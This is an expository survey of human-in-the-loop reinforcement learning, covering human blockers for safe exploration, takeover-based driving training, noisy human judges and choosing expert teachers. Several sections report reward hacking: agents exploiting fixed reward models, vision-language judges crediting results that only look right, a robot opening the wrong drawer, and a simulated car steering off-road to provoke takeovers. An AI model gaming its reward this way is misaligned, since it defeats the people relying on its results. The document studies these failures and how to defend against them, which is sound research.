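The user of an artificial arm can also train its controller. In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Pilarski and colleagues (2011) used electrical signals from a person's muscles to control an arm. The controller's only guidance was occasional reward or punishment from a human trainer. It learned successful movements without a detailed description of the task, which would let patients or clinic staff adapt it to their own needs. The feedback was live but the arm was simulated, so a bad movement could not hurt anyone.

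### Patients and clinicians as different experts

A patient knows whether a gait is comfortable, while a physiotherapist may know that it will strain a knee. Patients and health providers can also have different priorities for drugs. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (Templin, Song et al., 2026) cites a study that asked both groups about six properties of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Patients cared most about a low risk of liver damage, followed by how and how often they had to take the drug. Providers ranked the method and frequency of taking it last. Neither group was wrong, but a reward model fitted to both groups' answers together would hide the difference.

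PiPrO keeps the two views apart. It makes one prediction from a description of the case written for the community and another from a description written for physicians, and combines them as

$$\alpha\, c + (1-\alpha)\, d,$$

where $c$ is the community score, $d$ is the physician score and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The algorithm learns $\alpha$ by trying different values and observing how well the resulting recommendations agree with feedback from both groups.

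Templin and colleagues tested this only in simulation, on 10,000 cases. Feedback from the simulated community was plentiful but contained random errors. The simulated physicians answered only some of the questions and predicted too often that a patient would take the medicine. The algorithm gave more weight to the physicians as the community's answers became less reliable, and more weight to the community as the physicians became more biased.

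However, the algorithm often moved $\alpha$ too far. Predictions were most accurate with $\alpha$ between about 0.4 and 0.6, but when only one group was unreliable, the algorithm moved it close to 0 or 1, because it adjusted $\alpha$ to match the feedback rather than the true outcomes. The simulation also leaves out the kind of disagreement that motivated it. Every simulated case has one true outcome, which both groups report with different kinds of error. In the cholesterol example, patients and providers want different things, and no outcome can show which of them is correct.

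Medical language models make it easier to use clinicians' judgement during training, because a doctor can reject a dangerous answer before any patient sees it. In *Zhongjing* (2023), Yang, Zhao and colleagues trained a Chinese medical model on written material that included 70,000 real conversations between doctors and patients. They then applied RLHF, using rankings of the model's answers by people with medical training. The model gave safer answers and followed instructions better with this last stage than without it. The tests rated written answers and did not measure patients' health. Silver and Sutton criticised this kind of feedback because the expert judges the advice before anyone has acted on it.

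The AI Clinician's reward is survival, but whether survival is the right goal is partly for the patient to decide. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* that for some frail or very ill patients sepsis is the natural end of life, and that aggressive treatment may only prolong their suffering. Two of the five authors, including Komorowski, helped build the AI Clinician. They now want such systems to take account of patients' stated wishes and support conversations about the goals of care.

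## Safety: preventing harm during training and after it

A person who blocks a dangerous action prevents harm at that moment, but the agent may be no safer once the person is gone. It is easy to confuse *training safety*, which means that the agent does little harm while it learns, with *deployment safety*, which means that the trained policy does little harm when it runs without supervision. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, define safe reinforcement learning partly as respecting safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", which leaves open whether a method must respect them in both.

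Suppose a robot learns to wash wine glasses. If a person catches every glass that slips, nothing breaks in training, but the robot may still drop glasses when it works alone. If nobody helps, it may break 200 glasses before it learns a grip that never fails. That is acceptable because glasses are cheap, but patients and pedestrians must be protected during training too.

### Why trial and error cannot prevent the first accident

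*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) defines a catastrophic action as one that the agent's human overseer would never accept, even at the start of training. For example, a car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it may not hit anyone. An agent that starts without prior knowledge and learns only by trial and error can discover that an action is catastrophic only by taking it or a similar one. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the agent has to incur it before learning from it.

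The agent therefore needs knowledge from somewhere else. It could practise in a simulator, but Saunders and colleagues point out that nobody can simulate people accurately for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. It could start by imitating a careful person, but it won't match that person's actions everywhere, and later practice can bring dangerous actions back. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) add that nobody can guarantee safety at every step of training without prior knowledge of how the environment responds to actions.

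### A person blocks actions, then a classifier takes over

In Saunders and colleagues' method, a person sees each action the agent chooses before the game carries it out. If the action would be catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of its usual reward. The system records each situation, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.

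After about 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a classifier, the *blocker*, to make the same decisions. It then supervised the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. Letting a catastrophe through is much worse than stopping a harmless move, so the researchers first set the blocker to stop anything slightly suspicious, then relaxed it just enough for the agent to learn the game.

Losing a life in an Atari game causes no real harm, so the researchers had to choose which game events to count as catastrophes. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 of them in each game.

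| Game | Catastrophe | With the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 per frame, down from 0.005 |

The agents still learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well. In Road Runner, deaths fell by a factor of 50, but one still occurred every 10,000 frames. The character can die in more varied ways in that game, and the classifier failed in some situations the agent reached. An earlier version of the classifier allowed 20 times as many deaths. The researchers improved it by spending 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retraining it.

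The Pong blocker also worked with other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. So, at least in a simple case, a person doesn't have to repeat the work for every new agent.

### Why penalties alone did not work

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that a person protected only at first. Afterwards, the only safeguard was a penalty for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not seem to approach zero in any of the games.

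In Pong, the reason was *catastrophic forgetting*, a neural network's tendency to lose what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Once the agent avoids the bottom of the screen, its recent experience contains few examples of what happens there. Further training can then erase what it learned, until the agent returns there and relearns it.

The researchers checked this by counting how often a trained agent attempted the forbidden move while the blocker was on. It made about 12 attempts per 1,000 episodes while it was still learning and 3 with learning switched off. With learning off, it made none when it always chose the action it rated most likely to be right. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30% as training continued.

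The blocker therefore has to stay on permanently. The agent and blocker together may be safe in deployment, but the agent alone is not.

### What the labels cost

The human time needed to train a blocker is

$$C = t \times N,$$

where $t$ is the time per label and $N$ is the number of labels. At 0.1 seconds each, three hours of work produces $10{,}800/0.1 = 108{,}000$ labels. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, report roughly this speed and duration for their simplest tasks, in which a person had only to recognise an obstacle.

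Most labels describe harmless moments, while the blocker also needs enough examples of danger. Saunders and colleagues therefore rewrite the formula as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of dangerous examples needed and $\rho$ is the number of observations a person must check to find one. In Pong, a label took 0.8 seconds, one observation in 166 was dangerous, and 120 dangerous examples were enough. That comes to 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

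The ratio of all observations to dangerous ones, $\rho$, rises as dangers become rarer. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was dangerous. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching. Training a blocker therefore takes more human time when the agent is more careful.

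Subtler dangers raise $N_{\text{cat}}$, because the classifier needs more examples to tell them from harmless situations. They probably raise $t$ too, since a person has to look longer. Some dangers appear only late in a task. Saunders and colleagues estimate that someone would have to watch an agent play Montezuma's Revenge for at least a year to see it reach all the rooms with ledges.

Xu's team reduced the human effort required by making dangerous situations more common. They hid the penalty for hitting an obstacle from the agent, so it didn't quickly learn to avoid obstacles, and sometimes started it near one. This works well in a simulator, but on a real machine it would mean deliberately making accidents more likely.

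### Seeing the danger and knowing what to do

Blocking works only if the person recognises the danger in time and knows a safe alternative. Saunders and colleagues made both easier by slowing the games down and choosing catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. Many accidents can't be prevented that late. For example, a Pong player about to lose a point may have made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier.

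Xu and colleagues tested this difference with a simulated puck that had to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In one version, the puck could stop in a single step. In the other, its top speed was 0.025 units per step and it could slow down by only 0.002 per step. Stopping from top speed therefore took 13 steps, and blocking only the last move before the boundary would not have kept the puck out.

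Like the Minecraft agent Dreamer, their system learns a world model, which it uses to look several steps ahead before each move. If the blocker detects a catastrophe anywhere on the predicted path, a planner searches for a safer action. This almost eliminated catastrophes in both puck tasks, while an adapted version of Saunders's method worked well only when the puck could stop at once. On harder tasks with a robot arm and a four-legged robot, looking ahead reduced catastrophes but did not bring them close to zero. Designers also need to know something about the task to ensure that the system looks far enough ahead.

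An agent can also do most of its learning inside such a model. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) reports about a tenth as many unsafe acts as reinforcement learning typically requires, provided people can recognise unsafe situations. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), agents trained entirely inside a learned simulator, so they caused no violations outside it during training. In a driving task, an ordinary agent that trained in the actual environment spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass and still sometimes drove onto it after training. However, a learned simulator is limited by the recordings used to train it, and somebody has to collect those safely.

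Experiments with robot operators suggest that people time their interventions unreliably. For *GAINS*, two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

People may also choose the wrong action when they step in. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots during training. In only 52% to 70% of corrections would the person's action lead to more future reward than the robot's. But they mostly stepped in because the robot had stopped making progress, so this is weak evidence of how well they would choose in an emergency.

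### Taking the wheel in simulated traffic

Driving is a natural way to test human feedback because most adults can already drive. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trained an agent in simulated traffic while a person sat at a steering wheel, ready to take over. Their method, HACO, uses no reward from the simulator. When the person takes over, HACO raises the estimated value of the person's action and lowers the estimated value of the action the agent proposed. Training took 50 minutes, and the person controlled 28% of the steps.

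Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, developed a related method, PVP. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, combined PVP with another learning algorithm to create H-DSAC. The table compares each method with an ordinary reward-based algorithm from the same study. All crashes happened in simulation, and nobody helped during the test drives.

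| Method | Training steps | Crashes in training | Crashes per test drive | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO, with a person | 30,000 | 30 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SAC, without | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 0.73 | 82% |
| PVP, with a person | 40,000 | 77 | 0.90 | 86% |
| TD3, without | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 0.47 | 70% |
| H-DSAC, with a person | 50,000 | 32 | 0.31 | 83% |
| DSAC, without | 1,000,000 | 7,440 | 0.47 | 77% |

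Human takeover greatly reduced total crashes in training, but only H-DSAC improved safety in deployment. When driving alone, HACO's agent crashed about as often as its counterpart. PVP's agent crashed more often than its counterpart, though it also completed more drives and so had more opportunities to crash.

Much of the reduction in crashes during training came from learning faster. HACO had about 1.0 crash per 1,000 steps and SAC had 2.8, so the driver's presence cut the rate to roughly a third, and shorter training accounted for the rest of the drop in total crashes. PVP's rate of 1.9 was no lower than TD3's 1.7. H-DSAC shows the clearest protection, with a rate of 0.6 compared with 7.4 without a driver. These averages probably understate what the drivers prevented, because the unaided agents' figures include long periods after they had improved.

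Thirty crashes in 50 minutes would be intolerable on a real road, but the simulator's traffic is difficult even for people. In PVP's tests, a person driving alone for 30,000 steps crashed 39 times, so a human supervisor can't be expected to prevent every crash.

### When an agent learns to rely on its supervisor

HACO needs a penalty for actions that trigger a human takeover. When Li, Peng and Zhou removed it, the agent learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road, because the person then took control and the algorithm assigned a high value to what followed. The agent had come to rely on these takeovers, so in tests without a person it kept leaving the road and completed no drives.

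Setting the penalty is difficult because people react late. With a fixed penalty for every takeover, the agent learned to stay where it started. The researchers think the penalty often fell on a correct action that followed the real mistake. HACO therefore penalises the agent less when its action resembles the person's. The motionless agent had only 0.42 crashes per test drive, about half as many as the full method, so a low crash count can mean that the agent isn't driving.

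A supervisor's habits can also shape the policy. Supervisors usually slowed the car to rescue it, and the trained agent drove slowly and often gave way at junctions. That may be safer in some traffic, but Li, Peng and Zhou count it as a limitation.

Supervision also depends on the controls and on how predictable the agent is. When Peng and colleagues repeated HACO with a keyboard, in a single run, the car crashed 130 times during training and the trained agent completed only 14% of its test drives. People found it hard to supervise agents whose actions were partly random, because the car kept swerving and could suddenly head for the roadside. PVP's agent therefore always takes the action it currently rates best. PVP still assumes that the person pays attention throughout and always demonstrates good driving.

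Li, Wang and colleagues also trained a real vehicle on campus roads for 100,000 steps, with a driver ready to take over. Takeovers became less frequent, rose again when the vehicle met more pedestrians, cyclists and cars, and then fell. After 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete its training route alone, and it later drove a second route. This shows the approach is practical, but the paper gives no crash count for the real vehicle and does not compare it with one trained without human help.

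### Counting violations in robot training

As with driving, the most detailed counts of safety violations by robots come from simulation. In *GAINS*, a person decided when to interrupt a simulated robot arm, and a program supplied the correction. Violations included leaving the work area, moving too fast and hitting itself. At each step, the robot compared the worse outcomes it predicted for several actions and chose the action for which they were least bad. With human interruptions but without this comparison, it committed an average of 28 more violations during training on a box-arranging task, and its success rate fell by 13%.

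Daneshmand and colleagues replaced the human operator with a recovery program that takes over when a simulated legged robot leaves a safe range of positions. On three robots, their method led to 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls during training than PPO. But the researchers had already trained the recovery program by reinforcement learning, and these figures exclude any falls from that training. A human operator also brings knowledge gained elsewhere, sometimes through accidents that researchers don't count in their experiments.

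Stronger guarantees require precise knowledge of how the robot moves. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tests *safety filters*, programs that check each action and replace unsafe ones. A filter calculated from known dynamics allowed no violations in training, but the exact calculation becomes impractical when more than six continuous numbers describe the situation. Tasks with more than 40 such numbers needed a learned filter, which made violations much rarer but could not guarantee that none would occur.

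### Whether the trained policy is safe alone

Better performance doesn't necessarily make a policy safer. *SafeManip* (2026) compares three ways of training the same robot model for kitchen tasks. The success rate rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, but the violation rate stayed at about 5% in situations where a violation was possible. The more capable versions lost their grip less often but made other mistakes more often, such as failing to keep things inside their containers.

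Training for safety may not be enough either. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026), a policy trained with a safe reinforcement learning method still broke limits about ten times a second on a real humanoid robot. A filter that corrected the policy's actions while the robot ran reduced the rate to 0.8 times a second.

Protection during training can carry over after it ends, however. *CBF-RL* (2025) filters unsafe actions while the agent learns in simulation and also rewards it for choosing safer actions itself. The resulting policy let a real humanoid robot avoid obstacles and climb stairs with the filter switched off. Engineers had written the safety limits mathematically in advance, so the agent had a consistent rule to learn. Feedback is much less consistent when a person steps in late or for different reasons each time.

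## Reliability: mistaken judges and imperfect reward models

The fourth premise of the argument for adding a human is that the finished policy is at least as reliable as one trained without feedback. Inconsistent feedback could undermine this premise, depending on which of a judge's mistakes training cancels and which it magnifies.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a US framework for managing AI risks, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". It treats robustness, the ability to keep performing well in varied circumstances, as a separate property. A robot in a home or factory needs both, so *reliable* here means that a policy performs as intended repeatedly and under changed conditions.

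A high average score guarantees neither. Suppose two robots each succeed in half of their attempts at ten chores. One always completes the same five and always fails the rest, so its owner can depend on it for those five. The other has an even chance at every chore, and its owner can't depend on it for any. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference as

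$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeed. The first robot scores 1 and the second scores 0. Rabanser and colleagues applied this and other measures to 15 AI models working as software agents, and found that recent gains in capability had improved reliability only slightly.

### Forty verdicts

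Suppose a robot learns a job correctly only if a judge gives 40 correct yes-or-no verdicts, and each verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. All 40 are right with a probability of $0.9^{40}$, or 1.5%. Asking several judges and taking the majority helps a great deal:

| Judges per verdict | Chance that a verdict is wrong | Chance that all 40 are right | Answers needed |
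|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.5% | 40 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 32% | 120 |
| 5 | 0.86% | 71% | 200 |

Majority voting reduces errors because independent judges rarely make the same mistake at the same time, but it can't correct a misconception they all share. If every judge believes that a plug resting against its socket is fully inserted, five judges will approve it as readily as one. Voting can even increase errors. If a misleading camera angle gives each judge a 60% chance of being wrong about a step, the majority of three judges is wrong 65% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 68% of the time.

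Mistakes affect most learning methods less than the one in this example, because a reward model is fitted to thousands of judgments and random errors partly cancel out. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models for a language model's answers on up to 300,000 comparisons from a simulated teacher. Adding noise to the teacher changed a third of its judgments, but performance still improved with the number of comparisons in much the same pattern.

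### Simulated judges with human failings

Many experiments use a simulated teacher that never errs. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduces less perfect ones. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Another chooses at random, with better clips more likely to win. A third gives more weight to the end of a clip, so that a step ten places before the last counts about a third as much as the last. A fourth calls a tie when the clips are about equally good, and a fifth skips the question when neither clip shows anything worthwhile.

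The researchers tested PEBBLE and a version of the 2017 comparison method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with teachers whose answers were always correct, but often did poorly with teachers that could choose the worse clip. Label smoothing, a standard technique that treats every answer as slightly uncertain, did not solve the problem.

On a hard task with a four-legged robot, teachers that sometimes rated two clips as equal or skipped the question produced better results than one that always picked the better clip. Adding an "I can't tell" button may therefore improve a policy with almost no extra effort.

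*RIME* (2024), a later method for learning from noisy preferences, uses the same kinds of simulated teacher. They make experiments quick and repeatable, but a program that reverses one answer in ten at random doesn't reproduce the consistent errors caused by a person's misconceptions.

### Nine Atari games with real and simulated judges

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) compared simulated teachers with people. An expert game tester recorded three to nine rounds of each of nine games. The agent, which had no access to the game's score, learned to imitate these recordings, then practised for 50 million steps using a reward model fitted to as many as 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips.

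The combination beat imitation alone in seven games, or eight by the count in the paper's results section. It was superhuman in Pong and Enduro, meaning it outscored the person who recorded the demonstrations. In Pong this was a low standard, because the expert lost by an average of eight points.

Demonstrations mattered most where exploration was hard. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically one round, improved performance significantly. Demonstrations also typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

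However, poor demonstrations or comparisons could do harm. In Enduro, the expert played relatively badly, and its demonstrations limited the agent's performance. In Private Eye, adding comparisons to imitation seriously damaged performance unless the system also ranked the expert's clips above the agent's.

Most of these runs used a simulated teacher. When contractors gave the answers, results were similar in most games, better in BeamRider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. Ibarz and colleagues gave the simulated teacher similar error rates and found that this had little effect in most games but significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and each informative answer matters more.

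Consistent errors by the judges explain much of the rest. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes missed on purpose to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judge penalised deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. More feedback of the same kind would have strengthened these habits.

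Judges also tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. Rewarding progress had helped the Enduro agent in 2017, but here it created what the paper calls "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. As in the alcove problem, a hint about where to look became part of the goal.

### How an agent exploits a fixed reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then took reward models from their most successful runs, stopped updating them and trained new agents on them from scratch. No new agent did significantly better than the original ones, although a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. Their predicted reward rose dramatically while their true score collapsed, because they had found behaviour that the reward model overrated.

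Optimising a policy more thoroughly can make it worse, even when the reward model is almost perfectly accurate. Suppose an honest strategy is worth 10 points and 1,000 other behaviours are worth nothing. The model scores all of these correctly except one useless behaviour, which it scores at 12. An agent that tries only ten of the useless behaviours has a 1% chance of finding the error, so it will usually settle on the honest strategy. An agent that tries them all will find the error and adopt the useless behaviour, and its true score will fall from 10 to 0.

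This is *over-optimisation*, a form of reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied it in language models, using a large fixed reward model in place of human judgement. As Aouad and colleagues summarise the result, the true reward first rises with the square root of the model's distance from its starting policy, then stalls or declines as training moves the model further away.

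Their own work shows how the number of comparisons limits the improvement. Roughly, the greatest possible gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the distance from the starting policy, measured as a KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, the policy has used up what the comparisons can support, and moving further risks exploiting errors. This gives a reason for penalising a policy that strays too far, as the cable robot's designers did. It also means that extra comparisons bring diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The experiments fitted this pattern closely, although they involved single answers to prompts, not long sequences of actions.

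Continuing to collect feedback also helps. In the example with 1,000 useless behaviours, the agent would soon start repeating the one that the model overrates. A judge would then see clips of it and rate it poorly, and after the model was updated, the agent would return to the honest strategy. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when feedback had stopped. With continuing feedback, the true score sometimes fell while the predicted reward rose, but the true score then recovered.

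This corrects the model's mistakes but not the judge's. A judge who shares the misconception will approve the bad behaviour when it appears, so the new answers will only confirm the error.

Fresh feedback can also hide weaknesses in the reward model. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained a simulated running robot with different amounts of practice between rounds of comparisons. With more practice, the robot ran better, but a new agent trained on the finished reward model did worse. Most comparisons then showed good running, and the researchers suspect the model had learned too little about the clumsy movements every new agent starts with.

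In a much simpler task, an agent had to stay in one of two rooms. The reward model had seen few examples from the other room and sometimes mistakenly gave that room high scores. Averaging five reward models removed the problem, probably because each made different errors in the unfamiliar room, as independent judges do. McKinney and colleagues used simulated answers throughout and warn that fixes from small experiments may not work on larger problems.

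### Judging appearance instead of results

Many robot projects now replace human observers with a model that scores camera images, and these models can give high scores to attempts that only look successful. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found that general-purpose vision-language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini, failed as robot judges mainly through reward hacking. For instance, they gave credit when an object was near its target or lined up with it, even though the task was unfinished. In an assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the predicted reward increased during training, but the robot never succeeded.

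Failures like these are easy to notice because nothing works, but *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a less obvious kind using the reward model Robometer. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Training on Robometer's scores raised its success rate from 17% to 27%, but also raised the share of attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer and failed the task, from 14% to 25%. Training on the true outcome raised success slightly more and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

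Anyone checking only the success rate would have concluded that the training had worked. Robometer's overall accuracy was also misleading. It scored a successful attempt above a failed one 85% of the time, but most of the failures were attempts that achieved very little. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure was 54%, hardly better than guessing.

The mathematics of this kind of training explains why both outcomes became more common. With a penalty for straying from the original policy $\pi_0$, the ideal new policy produces an attempt $\tau$ with probability

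$$\pi(\tau)\propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the attempt's score and a larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty. Suppose successes and wrong drawers both score high enough for training to double their weight relative to other failures. Successes then rise from 17% to 26% and wrong drawers from 14% to 21%, both at the expense of attempts that achieved nothing. The reward model doesn't have to score the wrong drawer above the right one. It only has to score it above the attempts it replaces.

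The problem also occurred on a physical arm. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8% of trials, compared with 24% for the policies trained on Robometer and 10% for those trained on the true outcome. Training on Robometer raised the success rate, but it also made the robot more likely to do something nobody had asked for.

*CriticHack* proposes a check that engineers can run before any training. They sort the original policy's attempts by outcome and see whether any type of failure scores above the attempts it could replace. The researchers used this check to predict which of three arrangements would cause trouble in a second task, stacking a red cube beside a decoy. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase them in the other two. The check requires somebody to think of the relevant kinds of failure in advance.

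The paper also tests a fix in which a program redraws each recording with every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its starting position, and Robometer scores the altered images. A robot that opened the wrong drawer then appears to have done nothing. With these scores, success rose by 14 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 2, about the same as with the true outcome. On the physical arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 11%.

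Success classifiers trained for a single task need similar care. *Physical AI* (2026) reports that HIL-SERL's users add examples to correct errors in its classifier. According to the survey, a classifier that is accurate on existing recordings may still be unreliable once training takes the robot into situations that the recordings don't cover.

### Late and inconsistent interventions

Errors can also reach the policy without passing through a reward model, when an operator takes over at the wrong moment. *GAINS* attributes its operators' inconsistent timing partly to fatigue but does not measure fatigue, so it doesn't show how much worse operators become over a long session.

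Some methods penalise the robot's actions just before a human takes over. If the human takes over late, the penalty can fall on a harmless movement, as it did with the simulated car. The same action can therefore look good in one episode and bad in the next, a difference that a single average hides.

*GAINS* instead estimates the range of results each action might produce and drops the most optimistic estimates. On the box-arranging task, it succeeded 94% of the time, well ahead of the alternatives. Replacing the range with an average clearly reduced that rate. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, its success rate passed 90% within an hour. A competing method that also learned from the timing of takeovers did badly with the plug, probably because the operator could not see clearly when to step in.

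To check reliability under changed conditions, the researchers also disturbed the simulated robots during tests. Robots trained with *GAINS* recovered in 80% of trials on average, far more often than those trained with HIL-SERL. Because a program supplied the corrections, these tests don't show how well the method works when corrections are clumsy.

### Clumsy corrections on a humanoid robot

*ROVE* (2026), from a team led by XPENG Robotics, deals with clumsy corrections. Its operators wore a virtual-reality headset and steered a humanoid robot with their body and hand movements. They usually took over when the robot was already close to failing, and first had to match its awkward posture. Even skilled operators hesitated, pulled the hand back or spent time adjusting.

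A policy trained with HG-DAgger, which copies all of the operators' corrections, was less successful than the original policy on both tasks and often hesitated as the operators had. RECAP, the method behind the espresso robot, also treats every expert correction as good, which is a much safer assumption for a simple arm and gripper than for a humanoid's whole body.

*ROVE* therefore divides each rescue into a period of adjustment and a period of real progress. It applies a large penalty at the end of the adjustment so that the later success doesn't raise the estimated value of the fumbling before it. A second network estimates how well the task can go from each position, giving more weight to better outcomes. Suppose half the recoveries from some position took 100 steps and half took 300. The ordinary average is 200, but if good outcomes count nine times as much as bad ones, the estimate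 is 120. A recovery heading for 300 steps then counts as much worse than expected, and training steers the policy towards the quicker one.

Over three rounds of practice and correction, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing marks from a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread into a toaster. On average, the method also outperformed HG-DAgger and a version of RECAP trained on the same robot's data. Each policy had only 20 whiteboard trials and 30 toaster trials, so the large gains are more convincing than the smaller differences. For instance, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover, with other settings equal, reduced success from 65% to 50%, which fits the explanation but is a difference of only three trials.

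## Expert time: when it is needed, what it costs and what can replace it

The second premise of the argument for adding a human is that some people already know what good behaviour looks like. That can mean three different abilities: recognising good behaviour, performing it, and knowing which mistakes matter. The operators who steered XPENG's humanoid, for example, knew what a clean whiteboard looks like, but their corrections were still clumsy.

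### A backflip and a drug dose

Anyone can see whether Hopper, a one-legged robot, has done a backflip and landed upright, even though hardly anyone could make it do so by controlling its joints by hand. The mistakes that matter are just as easy to see, so a layperson can judge the backflip about as well as a roboticist.

With drug doses, by contrast, setting a pump to a given number takes little skill, but few people can tell whether the number is right. The effect may take days to appear and depends on the patient's other illnesses, and some patients recover despite a bad dose. The judge must also know which error is worse. Too much of a blood thinner such as warfarin can cause bleeding and too little can allow a clot, and the greater danger varies from patient to patient. A layperson comparing two doses would be guessing, and thousands of such guesses would not replace an expert's judgment.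 Specialists also find doses hard to judge, as the sepsis experiment showed.

An expert can sometimes write down which mistakes matter, as in the instructions for the Ant robot's judges. An hour spent writing good instructions can replace days of expert judging. This works less well for setting patients' doses, because a written protocol covers the ordinary cases and a specialist still has to judge the unusual ones.

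### Choosing whom to ask

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) point out in *The Expertise Problem* that the reliability of an answer depends on both the person and the question. A heart specialist may be an excellent judge of heart problems but little better than a layperson at judging a skin complaint. A system with several teachers should therefore choose whom to ask for each question.

Their model adds one factor to the Bradley–Terry formula. The probability that a teacher prefers the better of two clips is

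$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}},$$

where $d$ is the difference in true reward and $\beta$ is the teacher's reliability on that particular comparison. If the clips differ by 2 points, a teacher with $\beta=1$ picks the better one 88% of the time, one with $\beta=0.1$ does so 55% of the time, and one with $\beta=0$ is tossing a coin. Each teacher's $\beta$ is highest at the centre of a specialty and falls towards zero further away.

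Daniels-Koch and Freedman trained PEBBLE to balance a pole on a cart and to make a two-legged robot walk, using feedback from four simulated teachers. When the system picked teachers at random, the average final reward was 396 for the pole and 259 for walking. When it always asked the teacher with the highest $\beta$, the averages rose to 756 and 890. Each average comes from only five runs, and the pole results varied widely, but the gain in walking is too large to be due to chance.

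When two clips fall within different teachers' specialties, no teacher can compare them reliably, so choosing the right teacher doesn't help. Asking only about similar clips raised the walking reward further, to 950, but lowered the pole reward to 580, possibly because many of the questions were uninformative. Combining similarity with the usual preference for pairs on which the reward models' predictions differ gave 939 for walking and 794 for the pole.

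The experiment shows how much a system could gain from knowing its teachers' specialties, but the researchers gave the system that information. They say that doing so would not be feasible with real people, and that their first attempts to estimate expertise suggested that estimating it would be hard.

### Learning whom to trust

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) also assumes that the system knows each teacher's reliability, but has the system pick the teacher whose answer should be most informative, who is not always the most accurate. A teacher who never errs always chooses the better option, whether it is slightly or much better, so the answers don't show how large the difference is. A teacher who sometimes errs does so more often when the options are close, so the error rate gives an idea of how far apart they are.

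*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) also accounts for what is lost by asking. In its main test, a program spends each day either recommending papers from one of three conferences to a student or asking one of three professors which kind of paper is more relevant. One professor answers at random, one almost at random and one almost perfectly. The program plans ahead and asks only when the answer is likely to improve later recommendations. It earned more reward than programs that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. When it could not choose which professor to ask, it typically failed to find the best conference.

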